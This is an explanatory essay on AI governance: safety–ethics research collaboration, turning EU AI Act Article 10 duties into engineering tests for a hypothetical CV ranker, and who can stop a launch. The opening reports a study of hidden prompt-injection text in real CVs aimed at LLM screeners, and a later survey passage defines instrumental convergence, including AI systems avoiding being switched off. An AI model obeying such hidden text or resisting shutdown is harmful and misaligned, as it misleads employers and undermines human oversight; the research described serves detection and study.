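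The evaluator also needs to know what applicants do in practice. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched about 197,000 real CVs from hireEZ, a recruitment software company, and found hidden text meant to influence screening software in about 1%. More than 90% of these injections contained no instructions, only content such as invisible lists of skills, so an evaluator who tested only for instructions would miss the most common kind. Among the 2,000 applicants in the example, these rates would mean about 20 CVs with hidden text, perhaps two of which give the model instructions.

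One of Zhang and colleagues' detectors compares an image of the page with the text a computer extracts from the page, to find words missing from the image. It also has to determine whether someone hid them on purpose. The evaluator would worry most about cheats the detector misses, while a lawyer might worry more about an honest applicant whose CV template left invisible text behind, especially if the company rejects her for cheating.

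### Who writes papers with whom

Safety and ethics researchers could learn these habits from each other by working together. In December 2025, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller published *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, a study of how often the two groups collaborate. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, then searched them for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". They used a language model to discard papers that weren't mainly about either field, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

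Each paper's score was its number of safety matches divided by its total number of matches. Papers that scored 1 counted as pure safety (44.6%), those that scored 0 as pure ethics (45.9%), and those in between as mixed (9.5%). Authors' scores were calculated from their papers in the same way, and the analysis of collaboration covered the 4,564 people who had written at least two papers.

Roytburg and Miller's main result was that 83.1% of co-author links joined two people from the same group. This share measures homophily, the tendency to associate with people like oneself. Some same-group links would occur by chance, so they kept every collaboration in place, reassigned the safety and ethics labels at random and measured again, about a thousand times. With two groups of similar size, random labels should put roughly half the links inside a group. The actual share was far higher than the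 shares random labels produced.

However, the shuffling test is too easy to pass. Authors get their labels from their papers, so people who write together tend to end up with the same label. Two people who wrote all their papers together must have identical scores, whatever they wrote about. Shuffling the authors' labels removes this similarity, so the real network looks more divided by comparison. A fairer test would shuffle the papers' labels and then score the authors again.

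The mixed authors are a bigger problem. They make up 51% of authors with two or more papers, but the 83.1% figure seems to come from a calculation with only two groups. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links are within their own group. For every 100 links between the groups, that implies about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, and 491 out of 591 is 83.1%. But someone with only safety papers can't share a paper with someone who has only ethics papers, so the 100 links must involve mixed authors. The calculation probably assigned these authors to whichever side most of their keywords came from. If so, the paper is wrong to conclude that four in five collaborations are between people who work exclusively on one field.

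The keywords are also rough. "Explainability" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so a paper on explaining loan refusals could land in either group or both. Roytburg and Miller tried the keywords on 225 papers they had sorted by hand. The safety list caught 91% of safety papers but also flagged 41% of the papers that didn't belong, while the ethics list caught 80% of ethics papers and flagged 56% of those that didn't belong. The language model removed most of the irrelevant papers, but the scores for the rest still came from keywords.

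The choice of conferences may instead make the study understate how far apart the groups are. Nine of the twelve are general machine-learning or language-processing conferences, so the study leaves out philosophers who publish in journals, lawyers who write for law reviews and safety researchers who post on forums. Those left out are probably further apart than people who go to the same conferences.

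The paper's other well-known claim, made in its abstract, is that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. The detailed results are for authors rather than papers. The best-connected 5% lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, the figure is still 86.4%, so almost all of this concentration comes from a few prolific people who connect everybody, including researchers in the same field.

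The share of pairs connected by a chain of five or fewer links is a better sign of separation. Such chains connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% if the labels were random, a real but modest gap. Only 15.0% of pairs within ethics are that close, so on this measure ethics researchers are further from one another than from safety researchers. The two fields probably collaborate less than they would if subject made no difference, but the 83.1% figure exaggerates the divide.

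### Distraction and impractical advice

Roytburg and Miller think two complaints help explain the divide. The ethics side complains that AI safety distracts from present harm. Money, talent and public attention are limited, so work on a possible future catastrophe leaves less for helping the women whom a CV ranker rejects today. The people who suffer most from current systems, often members of marginalised groups, have to wait for justice until someone has dealt with a danger that may never arrive.

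*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the factual claims behind this complaint largely unsupported. The UK's AI Safety Summit did emphasise existential risk, but international meetings naturally focus on global problems, much as a climate summit prioritises warming over habitat loss. Google searches for AI ethics had risen or held steady, and organisations in the field continued to get funding.

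This is weak evidence, since interest in ethics might have grown faster without the talk of extinction. But the people who make the complaint need evidence too, and recent setbacks don't provide it. The EU postponed its rules on hiring software partly because technical standards were late, and the American case against the hiring guidelines is based on the Constitution. Their best example may be the new state laws on frontier models, which focus on catastrophe, but nobody has shown that lawmakers would have passed a law on biased hiring tools instead.

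Another reply is that much safety research already deals with present problems. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of mostly peer-reviewed work, found a great deal of research on practical problems with current systems, such as how well they resist deliberate attacks. The hidden-text test is an example of this research. But a researcher can study today's models without studying anyone they harm, and only a tiny share of safety papers involve people, which suggests that this is common.

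Critics complain that ethicists' advice is hard to implement. An engineer told to make the CV ranker "more inclusive" has nothing to code or test. The criticism is often fair, and ethicists who want to influence a product need to be more specific.

But some advice is clear and still hard to carry out. To train the ranker on how well people did the job, instead of on whom recruiters picked, the company would have to get performance records from its customers, and it would still have no performance data on the applicants those customers rejected. Other advice isn't meant for engineers. If an ethicist recommends that an employer not rank applicants for a certain job, an executive can carry that out without any code. A rule can also be easy to implement without being good. The four-fifths ratio is exact, but a list with 30 women at the bottom can satisfy it.

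Roytburg and Miller suggest shared benchmarks that would require a model to resist attacks and treat groups fairly at the same time. For the CV ranker, such a test could check whether hidden text helps men more than women. An evaluator could do this with the same code and a second set of CVs.

### Familiarity with safety ideas

People may also disagree about AI risk because they haven't read the same things. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that advanced AI systems with different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. The figure was 58% for "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

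Experts who knew AI safety concepts were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were also less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risk, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

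Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. But worrying about AI could just as easily lead people to read about it. Only about 10% of recipients answered the survey, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply. The sample also included at most about ten safety researchers, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the study. They firmly rejected the idea that people can always turn an AI off, and they presumably knew the terms, so they may explain part of the gap.

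In a more direct test within the survey, Field randomly gave each participant one of four short texts and then asked for their views again. Three of the texts were warnings about technology, and one was an ordinary news story about AI. Opinions barely changed, and the texts had no clear effect. Reading a few pages is a weak test of what years of reading might do, but the result gives little support to the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments.

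The experts disagreed less about whether the work is worthwhile. About 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. Industry engineers and researchers rated that last statement 1.86 on average and safety researchers rated it 2.14, on a scale where 1 means strong disagreement. Both groups were small, so the difference means little. But if engineers like these resist a safety review of their own product, they probably don't do so because they think safety work is useless.

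## Turning legal text into engineering tasks

An engineer who supports a legal duty may still not know how to carry it out. The EU AI Act requires a CV ranker's data to be "sufficiently representative", for example, but nobody can test for that until someone has decided whom the data should represent and how closely. Turning a legal duty into engineering tasks takes six steps. The company decides whether the law applies, extracts the requirement from the text, interprets its open terms, sets a test, gives the task to a named person and keeps proof of the result. The company often has to go back a step, because a test may show that an earlier interpretation was unworkable.

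### Whether the law applies

The data rules in Article 10 of the AI Act cover only high-risk systems, so the lawyer first has to classify the CV ranker. She would probably start with the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which give practical examples. According to *Employment Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the high-risk examples include recruitment tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates.

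Having a recruiter make the final decision probably won't exempt the company from the rules. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, explains that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences the decision, even when a human has the last word. The Act also makes exceptions, such as for AI that only does preparatory work, but the law firm Cuatrecasas points out that they don't apply to systems that profile people. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, such as how well she would do a job, which is mainly what a CV ranker does. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, considers them a strong indication of the Commission's likely approach.

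The lawyer will still get the answer wrong if she misunderstands the product. Suppose the sales brochure describes a "CV reader" that copies degrees and dates into a form, but an engineer has since added a match score and sorted the forms by it. The product now ranks applicants, and the engineer may be the only person who knows.

She also needs to know how he built the ranker, because Article 10 covers only the test data if a high-risk system involves no training of a model. The ranker may just send each CV to a language model that the company rents. In that case, the engineer can tell her whether anyone has trained that model further on past applications. If nobody has, she must decide whether the original developer's training counts, which the text doesn't make clear.

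### What Article 10 requires

*Article 10*, a page in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, gives the wording as amended in July 2026. A company's training, validation and testing data must be relevant to the system's intended purpose, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and error-free. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people the system is meant to be used on, and take account of the place and setting of its intended use. A separate list covers how the company manages its data, including where they came from, how they were labelled, what they are supposed to measure, and what biases and gaps they may have.

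A short summary at the top of the same page says simply that the datasets must be free of errors. The Commission warns that its summaries aren't legally binding, but an engineer in a hurry could easily read only the summary and set himself an impossible target. He could also make the opposite mistake and read "to the best extent possible" as "if there is time".

Whether data is "representative" depends on the ranker's intended purpose, which the company defines in its own documents and sales material. If the company sells the ranker to employers in Germany, France and Spain, the lawyer would probably conclude that the data should resemble the people who apply to those employers, but she doesn't know whether it does. Suppose the engineer counts 50,000 past applications, of which 35,000 are German, 14,000 French and 1,000 Spanish. Spanish applications are 2% of the data, but the sales department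 expects them to be 25% of future applications. The company could collect more Spanish applications, or a product manager could decide not to sell in Spain yet.

The word "errors" is harder to turn into an engineering task. An engineer looks for duplicate CVs, impossible dates and garbled text, but the demand for relevant, representative and largely error-free data also extends to labels. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67*, a law firm's copy of one of the Act's explanatory passages, shows this, although recitals only guide interpretation and don't create duties of their own. When past recruiters rejected women who could do the job, those rejections are correct data if the label means "a recruiter invited this person", but errors if it means "this person could do the job". Article 10 requires the company to state what its data are supposed to measure, so the engineer's choice of target determines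 how many of its labels count as errors.

### Setting a test

Suppose the lawyer decides that the ranker must work about equally well in all three countries. The engineer could measure the share of capable applicants whom it shortlists, but he needs enough of them in each country to trust the result:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

Here n is the number of capable applicants, p is the share of them the ranker shortlists, and m is the margin of error at 95% confidence. He doesn't know p yet, so he uses 0.5, which gives the largest n. For a margin of five percentage points, he needs 385 capable Spanish applicants. If 30% of applicants can do the job, he must test the ranker on about 1,280 Spanish applications. The company has only 1,000, and he wanted most of those for training. To get a separate figure for Spanish women over 50, he would need about 25,700 Spanish applications if these women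 make up 5% of Spanish applicants.

The Act gives no number for any of this, so the lawyer has to tell the engineer which groups require their own figure, and the engineer has to tell her what a smaller test would miss. A test with a margin of ten points requires only a quarter as many applications, but about half the time it would miss a real gap of eight points, such as 85% of capable Germans against 77% of capable Spaniards.

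Label errors need a different test. The engineer could randomly pick past decisions on 200 men and 200 women and ask two experienced recruiters to mark the CVs again, without seeing names or the original decisions. Suppose they disagree with 8 of the decisions on men (4%) and 24 of those on women (12%). If half of the 50,000 applicants are women, that suggests about 4,000 wrong labels, give or take 1,300. Chance would rarely produce such a large difference between the sexes, so the ranker is likely to learn it as a pattern.

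Has the company then done its best? At three minutes a CV, re-marking everything would take 2,500 hours, well over a year's work for one person. Re-marking only the rejected women, perhaps 20,000 people, would take about 1,000 hours. The engineer can estimate these hours and how each option would change the ranking. The lawyer has to judge whether the company could defend re-marking only the women, and she may object that this corrects mistakes about women but not about men.

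A technical standard could settle some of these questions. StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI (prEN 18284)* describes a European draft that defines how to measure whether data are representative, relevant, complete and correct. If a system meets the harmonised standard for a requirement, the Act presumes that it complies with that requirement. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's timeline. Until the data standard is ready, the company has to choose its own thresholds and be able to explain them.

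### Checking for ethnic bias

The check on men and women is legally fairly simple, because the GDPR doesn't give a person's sex special protection. It does protect ethnicity, and the European Union's 2026 amendment sets six conditions for using such data to find and correct bias. A company may use the data only if no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can do the job effectively. It must limit reuse and apply strong security, including replacing names with codes. It must control and record who sees the data, and it must give no other party access. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It must also record why the data was strictly necessary.

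The lawyer can't tell whether synthetic data would be enough, so she has to ask the engineer. He might answer that invented CVs with names typical of different ethnic groups would show whether the ranker reacts to names, but not whether past recruiters misjudged one group's real applications more often. She can then decide whether that makes the real data strictly necessary. If he only says "we need ethnicity for fairness testing", she can't record why synthetic data wouldn't be enough.

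The duty to delete the data also makes the test hard to verify, because an auditor who arrives a year later can't rerun it. The engineer and the lawyer should agree beforehand which records to keep, such as the code, the totals for each group and the date of deletion. They should also agree who will run the test, since hiring an outside firm would probably break the rule against giving others access to the data.

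### Owners and proof

At the end of this process, the engineer should have a few tasks that look much like his other work. For the CV ranker they might be these:

| Task | Owner | Finished when | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the data with expected applicants in each country | Data engineer | Each country has about 1,280 reliably labelled test applications, or the company has stopped selling there | Dated counts and the sales forecast |
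| Re-mark 400 past decisions | Data engineer and two recruiters | The lawyer has accepted the remaining error rates for men and women | Marking guide, both recruiters' marks, list of corrections |
| Check for ethnic bias | Machine-learning engineer, once the privacy lawyer approves | The engineer has reported the results, corrected any bias and deleted the data | Reasons why other data wouldn't do, access log, date of deletion |
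| Review each new data source | Product manager | The lawyer has approved it before training starts | Change log with her approval |

The last task is easy to forget. An engineer who adds a new batch of applications from Portugal may think of this as routine maintenance, but the new data can make an accurate record of the old data useless.

### What data teams and legal teams expect of each other

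Many companies seem to work much less neatly than this. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (Wang, Groth and two colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 people in the EU between April and December 2025. Ten worked with data or models in banking, retail, transport, health and other industries, and four did legal and compliance work in auditing. Each interview lasted about an hour and included invented scenarios, because people may talk more freely about a hypothetical company's failings than about their own employer's.

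The data staff mostly thought of data quality as whatever keeps a model working, such as correct formats, stable distributions and a reliable pipeline, while legal teams thought of accountability and people's rights. Lawyers used "accuracy" to mean correct personal records, and engineers used it to describe statistical patterns in processed data. If the CV ranker's files give the wrong year for one woman's degree, a privacy lawyer sees a record she has a right to have corrected, whereas an engineer sees noise that won't affect a model trained on 50,000 people. Both are right, but a report that calls the data "accurate" could mislead one of them while satisfying the other.

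Data teams assumed that legal teams would give them detailed rules, while legal teams expected engineers to design compliant workflows. One data analyst said the data team thought legal was reviewing certain procedures, while legal thought the data team was controlling them. Both sides wanted to be involved earlier. A compliance specialist said that once legal had approved the first design, teams could feel free to do whatever they wanted until the next major review. But even a small change, such as adding a field from another source, can change the legal basis for using the data or how long the company may keep it.

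The study's title comes from a data scientist at a bank who had to work out, long after the event, why a model used certain fields. The software recorded what had changed between versions but not why the changes were allowed. The same person spent weeks each year writing a 200-page report explaining the technical work in plain language. In another scenario, involving a promising dataset of unknown origin, several people said they would block the data until someone had established how its owner had collected it, but a machine-learning engineer at a retailer admitted that the team might try it anyway "just to see if it helps".

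A study of fourteen people can show that such misunderstandings happen, but not how common they are. Wang and Groth recruited participants through professional networks and AI events and chose people with some experience of compliance, so the study leaves out engineers who know nothing about it. All four compliance specialists worked in auditing, and none of the ten data staff did. The study therefore doesn't seem to include both sides of any one dispute, and the analyst's account of what the legal team thought is secondhand. Still, the misunderstanding is plausible, because each side's assumption leaves the hardest part of the work to the other.

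### A 90-minute workshop

Most research on this problem describes it, but Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, tried to address it at a startup that makes AI tools for industrial training and work support. The company had about ten people in development and related jobs. Its products weren't high-risk under the AI Act, but its leaders wanted to prepare in case later ones were. The company was already certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but certification hadn't made the developers familiar with what the Act would require of their product, because the standard covers the organisation's processes, whereas the Act sets requirements for each system.

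Jarvers was a researcher on the study and the company's AI governance officer. He took the parts of the Act that mattered most to developers and reduced them to 14 requirements, drawing on earlier work that had involved legal scholars. Four requirements covered transparency, four covered performance (including logging and cybersecurity), and three covered human oversight and monitoring. Technical documentation, data governance and risk management had one each. He left out duties that fell mainly on the company's leaders or on outside inspectors. The list was then adapted to the company in two meetings with the chief technology officer.

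Three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner attended the workshop in November 2025. It lasted 90 minutes, the most the leadership would pay for, and took place during a strategy meeting that remote staff were already travelling to the office to attend. After a short presentation, the participants split into three groups, each with two of the six topics. They wrote down what the company already did, what the product needed and how they might meet each requirement. Then everyone placed the ideas on a chart of impact against effort. The researchers refined the results, agreed a 12-month plan with the chief technology officer and added the tasks to the software the developers already used to organise their work.

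Some requirements matched what the developers already wanted. The Act requires high-risk systems to log events, and the team wanted logs because customers often described errors incompletely. Two developers installed a logging tool in two days, about 32 hours of work in total. Even this task had to compete with product work. When they ran into a technical problem on the first day, the chief technology officer allowed only one more day because a customer was waiting for a delivery.

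Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos say the tool only partly meets the logging rule, because it doesn't identify the people who verify the system's results. But the Act requires that detail only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. The startup may therefore have recorded a gap that wouldn't exist even if its product became high-risk. A mistake in the first step, deciding which rules apply, can easily create unnecessary work for an engineer.

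The company already met other requirements, such as making sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. An audit found that its chatbot had a name that suggested it was AI, a familiar AI icon and an opening message warning that it could make mistakes. The product needed no changes, and checking and documenting this took about two hours.

The developers saw the remaining requirements as paperwork. They already looked for risks when they tested and debugged their code, and a formal process seemed to serve auditors. The governance officer interviewed three developers and drew diagrams of the system's architecture with them. This took about eight hours and covered part of the technical documentation. The developers called the documentation's value beyond compliance "negligible" and worried about keeping it up to date. Legal uncertainty made this worse, because the Commission hadn't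 produced the simplified documentation form that the Act promised small companies, so early work might have to be redone.

Data governance, the subject of Article 10, also fell into this group. The startup used other companies' models instead of training its own, so its developers struggled to see what the rule required of them. A company that trains a CV ranker on past applications would have plenty to do to comply, and its engineers might see good data as part of making the product work.

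Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos argue that developers engage with a duty when they can see that it helps users or themselves, and may comply only superficially when it seems to help auditors. The chart supports the first claim, since duties that served users or developers scored high for impact, while documentation and formal risk management scored low despite the effort they took. But the study didn't test the second claim, because it didn't compare how well the team carried out the duties it liked and disliked. The developers also judged impact by what a task did for the product and its users. A job applicant whom a CV ranker rejects doesn't use the product, but she may gain the most from the documentation that developers find pointless, because without it nobody can check why the model ranked her as it did.

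The surveys provide limited evidence for the paper's claim that attitudes changed. Participants rated the same eight statements about governance before and after the workshop, but the paper doesn't compare the two sets of scores. It bases the claim mainly on a few written comments, including one from a participant who now saw governance "less like a necessary evil". Both surveys asked for names, and the colleague who ran them was responsible for governance, so some people may have answered politely. Still, seven of the eight participants agreed afterwards that governance competes with product quality for time and resources, and one complained that the requirements "could mean everything and nothing".

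An outside researcher helped run the workshop and took her own notes, and Papakyriakopoulos, who had no ties to the company, reviewed the work every week. These precautions help, but Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos acknowledge that Jarvers had a professional stake in the project's success. The paper also follows only eight weeks of work at a single company, which had helpful managers, existing certificates and no immediate legal deadline. The study shows that a small team can quickly turn part of the Act into real tasks, but not that the workshop was the reason, because a governance officer who simply assigned the same tasks might have got the same results.

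### Go-betweens

Jarvers had been translating alone before the workshop, and many companies also rely on one person. Interviewees in *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* describe "compliance champions" who turn regulatory guidance into steps for engineers on top of an already heavy workload. If a champion leaves, the company may lose the only person who knows why a rule became a particular test.

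Privacy engineers do this work more formally. *Understanding the Implementation of Technical Measures in the Process of Data Privacy* (2022), another interview study, found that privacy engineers guide software engineers on building systems that protect privacy. They talk to legal and technical specialists to stay up to date, but may take instructions from an engineering manager. Below management level, engineers' main legal contact was the data protection officer. Other legal staff talked to technical leaders much more often than to the engineers who would do the work, and direct contact with those engineers seemed rarest.

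A chain like this saves the lawyers' time, but each person in it can lose a detail. The lawyer might tell a technical director that the CV data must be "representative of applicants in each market". If the privacy engineer hears only "representative" and the data engineer hears "balanced", the data engineer may complete the task he received by adding women until they are half the dataset, without fixing the Spanish problem.

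A go-between also needs influence. *Privacy Engineering in the Wild* (2022) reported that laws such as the GDPR had improved practitioners' behaviour and company culture, but concluded that privacy engineering depends on the commitment of top managers. Yener and colleagues' study of American job adverts showed that employers rarely advertise for privacy engineers.

Another solution is to remove the chain and have lawyers and engineers work together. Cohere does this by putting them on the same team. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* describes several looser versions. Mastercard's core team screens AI projects and brings in a specialist, such as an intellectual property lawyer, when it finds a particular risk. At TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company, executives appoint "data stewards" in each part of the business, who get special training and help colleagues complete impact assessments.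 Engineers, policy staff and risk staff there also started meeting informally, and now review new uses of AI together every month. For the CV ranker, a steward on the product team might notice that the company was about to start selling in Spain before the legal department did.

The companies supplied these accounts themselves, so they probably chose arrangements they were proud of. None compares teams that have a lawyer or a steward with teams that don't.

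### Shared tools and shared knowledge

Boston Consulting Group (BCG) tries to solve the problem with software. It compared commercial products for managing AI risk, found none that met its needs and built its own. The tool lists every internal and client project. Before a project starts, consultants get a first assessment of its risks and the safeguards it would need. If the project goes ahead, a full assessment covers business, technical, security, data protection, legal and ethical risks. Specialists in each area enter the safeguards they require, and the teams update the entries as they build. The executives responsible can see the changes as they happen.

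A lawyer and an engineer who use such a tool at least look at the same description of the system. BCG says the tool gave its teams a common language for risks, which is plausible, but this is the company's own assessment. BCG also runs enough projects to justify the cost, while a startup with ten developers would probably do better with a spreadsheet. With either, the lawyer and the engineer still have to decide what "sufficiently representative" means for Spanish applicants. If the lawyer enters "ensure representative data" and the engineer ticks "done", the tool will record the task as complete even if they understood it differently.

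Lack of knowledge may be a bigger problem than lack of contact. In the survey for *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, 49% of respondents named poor understanding of AI as an obstacle to governing it, and 49% named poor understanding of compliance duties. No obstacle was named more often, while 24% named a lack of structured communication and 15% named a governance team isolated from other teams. The survey took place before the AI Act entered into force, so both kinds of knowledge may have improved since. The respondents were also mostly interested in privacy, and they may notice gaps in engineers' knowledge of the law more readily than gaps in their own knowledge of statistics.

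If the survey is right, meetings between lawyers and engineers may achieve little unless each learns some of the other's subject, and meetings alone may not teach them enough. Organisations with an AI governance committee, which usually brings several departments together, were less likely to report unclear expectations or weak representation among senior managers. But they had no statistically significant advantage in understanding either AI or compliance duties. This is only a correlation, and committees may exist mainly to make decisions rather than to teach their members.

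### Tested and untested remedies

Of these remedies, only the startup's workshop has been tested in a study that followed the results, and that study had no comparison group. Companies already use go-betweens, mixed teams and BCG's tool, which shows that these remedies are practical but not how much they help.

Other remedies are still mostly requests. The people Wang and Groth interviewed wanted software that records where each piece of data went and why the company is allowed to use it. They wanted deletion that reaches copies and derived data, standard tests for fairness, and documents that update automatically when the data change. They also asked for templates, named owners, regular reviews and recognition for preventing problems. Nobody in the study tested any of these. Named owners should be the easiest to try, and they would directly address the confusion over who was reviewing what.

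The European Union's 2026 amendment offers the simplified documentation form to somewhat larger companies as well as small and medium-sized ones. The form could save the startup's developers some work, but it wouldn't by itself convince them that documentation is useful.

Engineers can also use published guides that match the law to their usual practices. The appliedAI Institute's *Data Governance* does this for Article 10 and identifies the practices that a team can automate. Such a guide can save a small company weeks of reading, but it is an interpretation of the law and can be wrong. *Data Governance* says Article 10 requires data to be "free from bias", but the article requires companies to look for biases likely to cause certain harms, including unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against those they find. An engineer trying to meet the guide's standard could never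 finish, even though a lawyer who knew the original text might have approved the work months earlier.

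## Who can delay or stop a launch

Suppose the CV ranker is due to launch on Monday, and the company hasn't finished testing it on Spanish applications. The lawyer and the engineer may agree on what the AI Act requires and how far the company is from meeting it. The launch will still go ahead unless one of them has the power to delay it or can persuade someone who does.

### Advice, approval and veto

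An adviser gives an opinion, which the decision-maker may ignore. An approver must agree before the launch can go ahead, though a more senior executive can usually overrule her. Someone with a veto can stop the launch, and nobody responsible for the product's sales can overrule her.

At the launch review, an ethics lead might object to the missing Spanish test. If she is an adviser, the product manager can promise the figures for April and still launch on Monday. If she is an approver, the release needs her signature, so the product manager has to finish the test, leave Spain out of the launch or ask a vice-president to sign in her place. The vice-president may well sign, but that takes a few days and puts his name on the decision. If she has a veto, the vice-president can't sign in her place, and the product stays out of Spain until she has seen the results or a board committee has overruled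 her.

| | If the reviewer objects | If the reviewer doesn't answer | Who can launch anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The product manager decides what to do about it | The launch goes ahead | The product manager |
| Approval | The launch waits | The launch waits | A senior executive who overrules the reviewer |
| Veto | The launch stops | The launch goes ahead, unless it also needs her approval | Nobody responsible for the product's sales |

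If a launch needs a reviewer's approval, a busy reviewer can delay it just by not reading the file. Product teams understandably dislike this, and a company may respond by treating five working days without an answer as approval. A reviewer with 40 files waiting is then back to being an adviser on most of them, because those launches can go ahead before she answers.

A reviewer's power may also cover only part of the product. A privacy lawyer might be able to forbid the use of applicants' ethnicity data but only advise on how the model ranks people. Approval can also go out of date. If the engineer retrains the ranker in May on Portuguese applications, the approval from March no longer covers what the company is selling, and he may not know he has to ask again.

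Formal rules don't always show who has the power to delay or stop a launch. An adviser who talks to the chief executive every week may stop more launches than an approver who has signed all 60 files that reached her. Those 60 signatures could mean that teams fixed their products before she signed, or that she signed without reading the files. To find out, someone would have to compare the products before and after her review.

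The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, gives data protection officers unusual protection. They advise on impact assessments and report to top management, and their employer may not instruct them in how they do this, or dismiss or penalise them for doing it. The employer can still reject their advice. But if an assessment shows a high risk that the company can't reduce, the company must consult the privacy regulator before it starts processing the data, and the regulator can forbid the processing.

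The AI Act creates no such officer, but from December 2027 the company will have to assess for itself whether the CV ranker meets the rules, and sign a declaration that it does, before selling it. The company can choose who signs. A compliance officer who must sign the declaration herself is in a strong position to argue about a missing test, whereas she can only give advice if someone else signs, such as the head of sales.

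### Rewards and blame

How people use their power depends partly on what they stand to gain or lose. Companies usually reward engineers and product managers for shipping and for how well the product performs. Compliance staff get little credit when a launch goes well but much of the blame if a regulator finds a violation.

Suppose that waiting four weeks for the Spanish test would cost the company €200,000 in sales, while a lawsuit over an untested product would cost €2 million. If p is the chance of that lawsuit, and the test would remove it, the company saves money by waiting only if

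p × €2,000,000 > €200,000

which means that p is above 10%. The product manager may want to launch even at 20%, because waiting costs him this year's bonus and he may be on another team by the time anyone sues. The compliance officer may want to wait even at 1%, because she gets none of the €200,000 and much of the blame. Both can be perfectly honest. The calculation also leaves out the Spanish applicants, whose losses cost the company nothing unless they complain.

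Ethics staff often have no figures to show what their work achieves. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019, all of whom did some work on responsible AI close to real products. Most said the lack of a suitable measure was one of their biggest problems. Their employers mostly judged them on work that brought in revenue. Some tried to describe what they did in clicks or new users, and others argued that fixing a problem before launch is much cheaper than fixing it afterwards.

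That last argument is sensible, but it is hard to prove for any one product. Ali and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, a study of the staff whom technology companies ask to bring ethics into their products. One interviewee, an intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged, had to find evidence that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose more money than slowing it down. He said he never saw evidence that concrete while he was there. Without it, the company carried on with whatever increased engagement.

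A fairness target would be of some help to ethics staff. An interviewee who had started an ethics programme was told early on that everything would change if the chief executive made fairness one of the company's main performance measures. Engineers wanted a target too. When another interviewee recommended tools for comparing how a model treats different groups, they asked whether the threshold was 80% or 85%, and he often had no clear answer. But some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees thought a misleading measure was more dangerous than none. They might be right, because an ethics lead whose bonus depended on the four-fifths ratio would have a reason to accept a shortlist padded to reach it.

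### Persuasion in place of authority

Across the interview studies, ethics staff seldom have the power to approve or veto a launch. Of the 26 people in the 2019 interviews, 14 worked on responsible AI alone and 11 did so as volunteers outside their official jobs. In several cases, the company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model that was already being prepared for release. Some of these volunteers risked their own promotion. A data scientist who helped the responsible AI team in his spare time had seen ethical problems, but said that more senior people made the decisions and didn't welcome scrutiny.

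By 2022, when Ali and colleagues did their fieldwork, more companies had dedicated ethics teams, but those teams still lacked authority. Interviewees mostly described product teams as agreeable. One former engineer said this goodwill did not extend to vice-presidents, none of whom wanted to help the ethics team get in the way of a colleague's launch. Product managers controlled the budget and the schedule, so an ethics worker who wanted a dataset relabelled might have to ask them to pay for it. Ethics staff apparently could not require reviews early in development or changes before launch. Another interviewee wanted leaders to require the reviews and to let ethics staff mandate the changes.

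Ethics staff learned to persuade product teams instead. One interviewee rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with them and said she was there to help them make a better product. Another asked around to learn who on a team the others listened to, then made sure that person was there when he presented his results. A third said she constantly worried about how often she could message an engineer before he got annoyed. These tactics sometimes worked, but they also meant that two products with the same fault could get different treatment because one had a friendlier manager. Ethics staff focused on teams that cared and sometimes gave up on those that didn't, which may well have had the most to fix.

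Reorganisations made this worse. The intern had three bosses in three months. An approval rule stays in place when managers change, but an ethics worker who relies on an understanding with one manager has to start again with the next.

Another problem was that teams often asked for an ethics review after training the model, shortly before the deadline. A reviewer who first sees the CV ranker in launch week can suggest a warning label, but acting on an objection to the choice of training target would mean starting again. People who joined at the design stage, when even an adviser can change a great deal, had much better experiences.

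People who objected repeatedly could put themselves at risk. One man left a company whose ethics programme he had started, because he expected to be the one who found a fault just before or after a launch and would then have to become a whistleblower without protection. He thought companies put this pressure on people too junior to make such decisions. Several interviewees said colleagues from marginalised groups faced more of this pressure, partly because they were more likely to feel they had to speak up.

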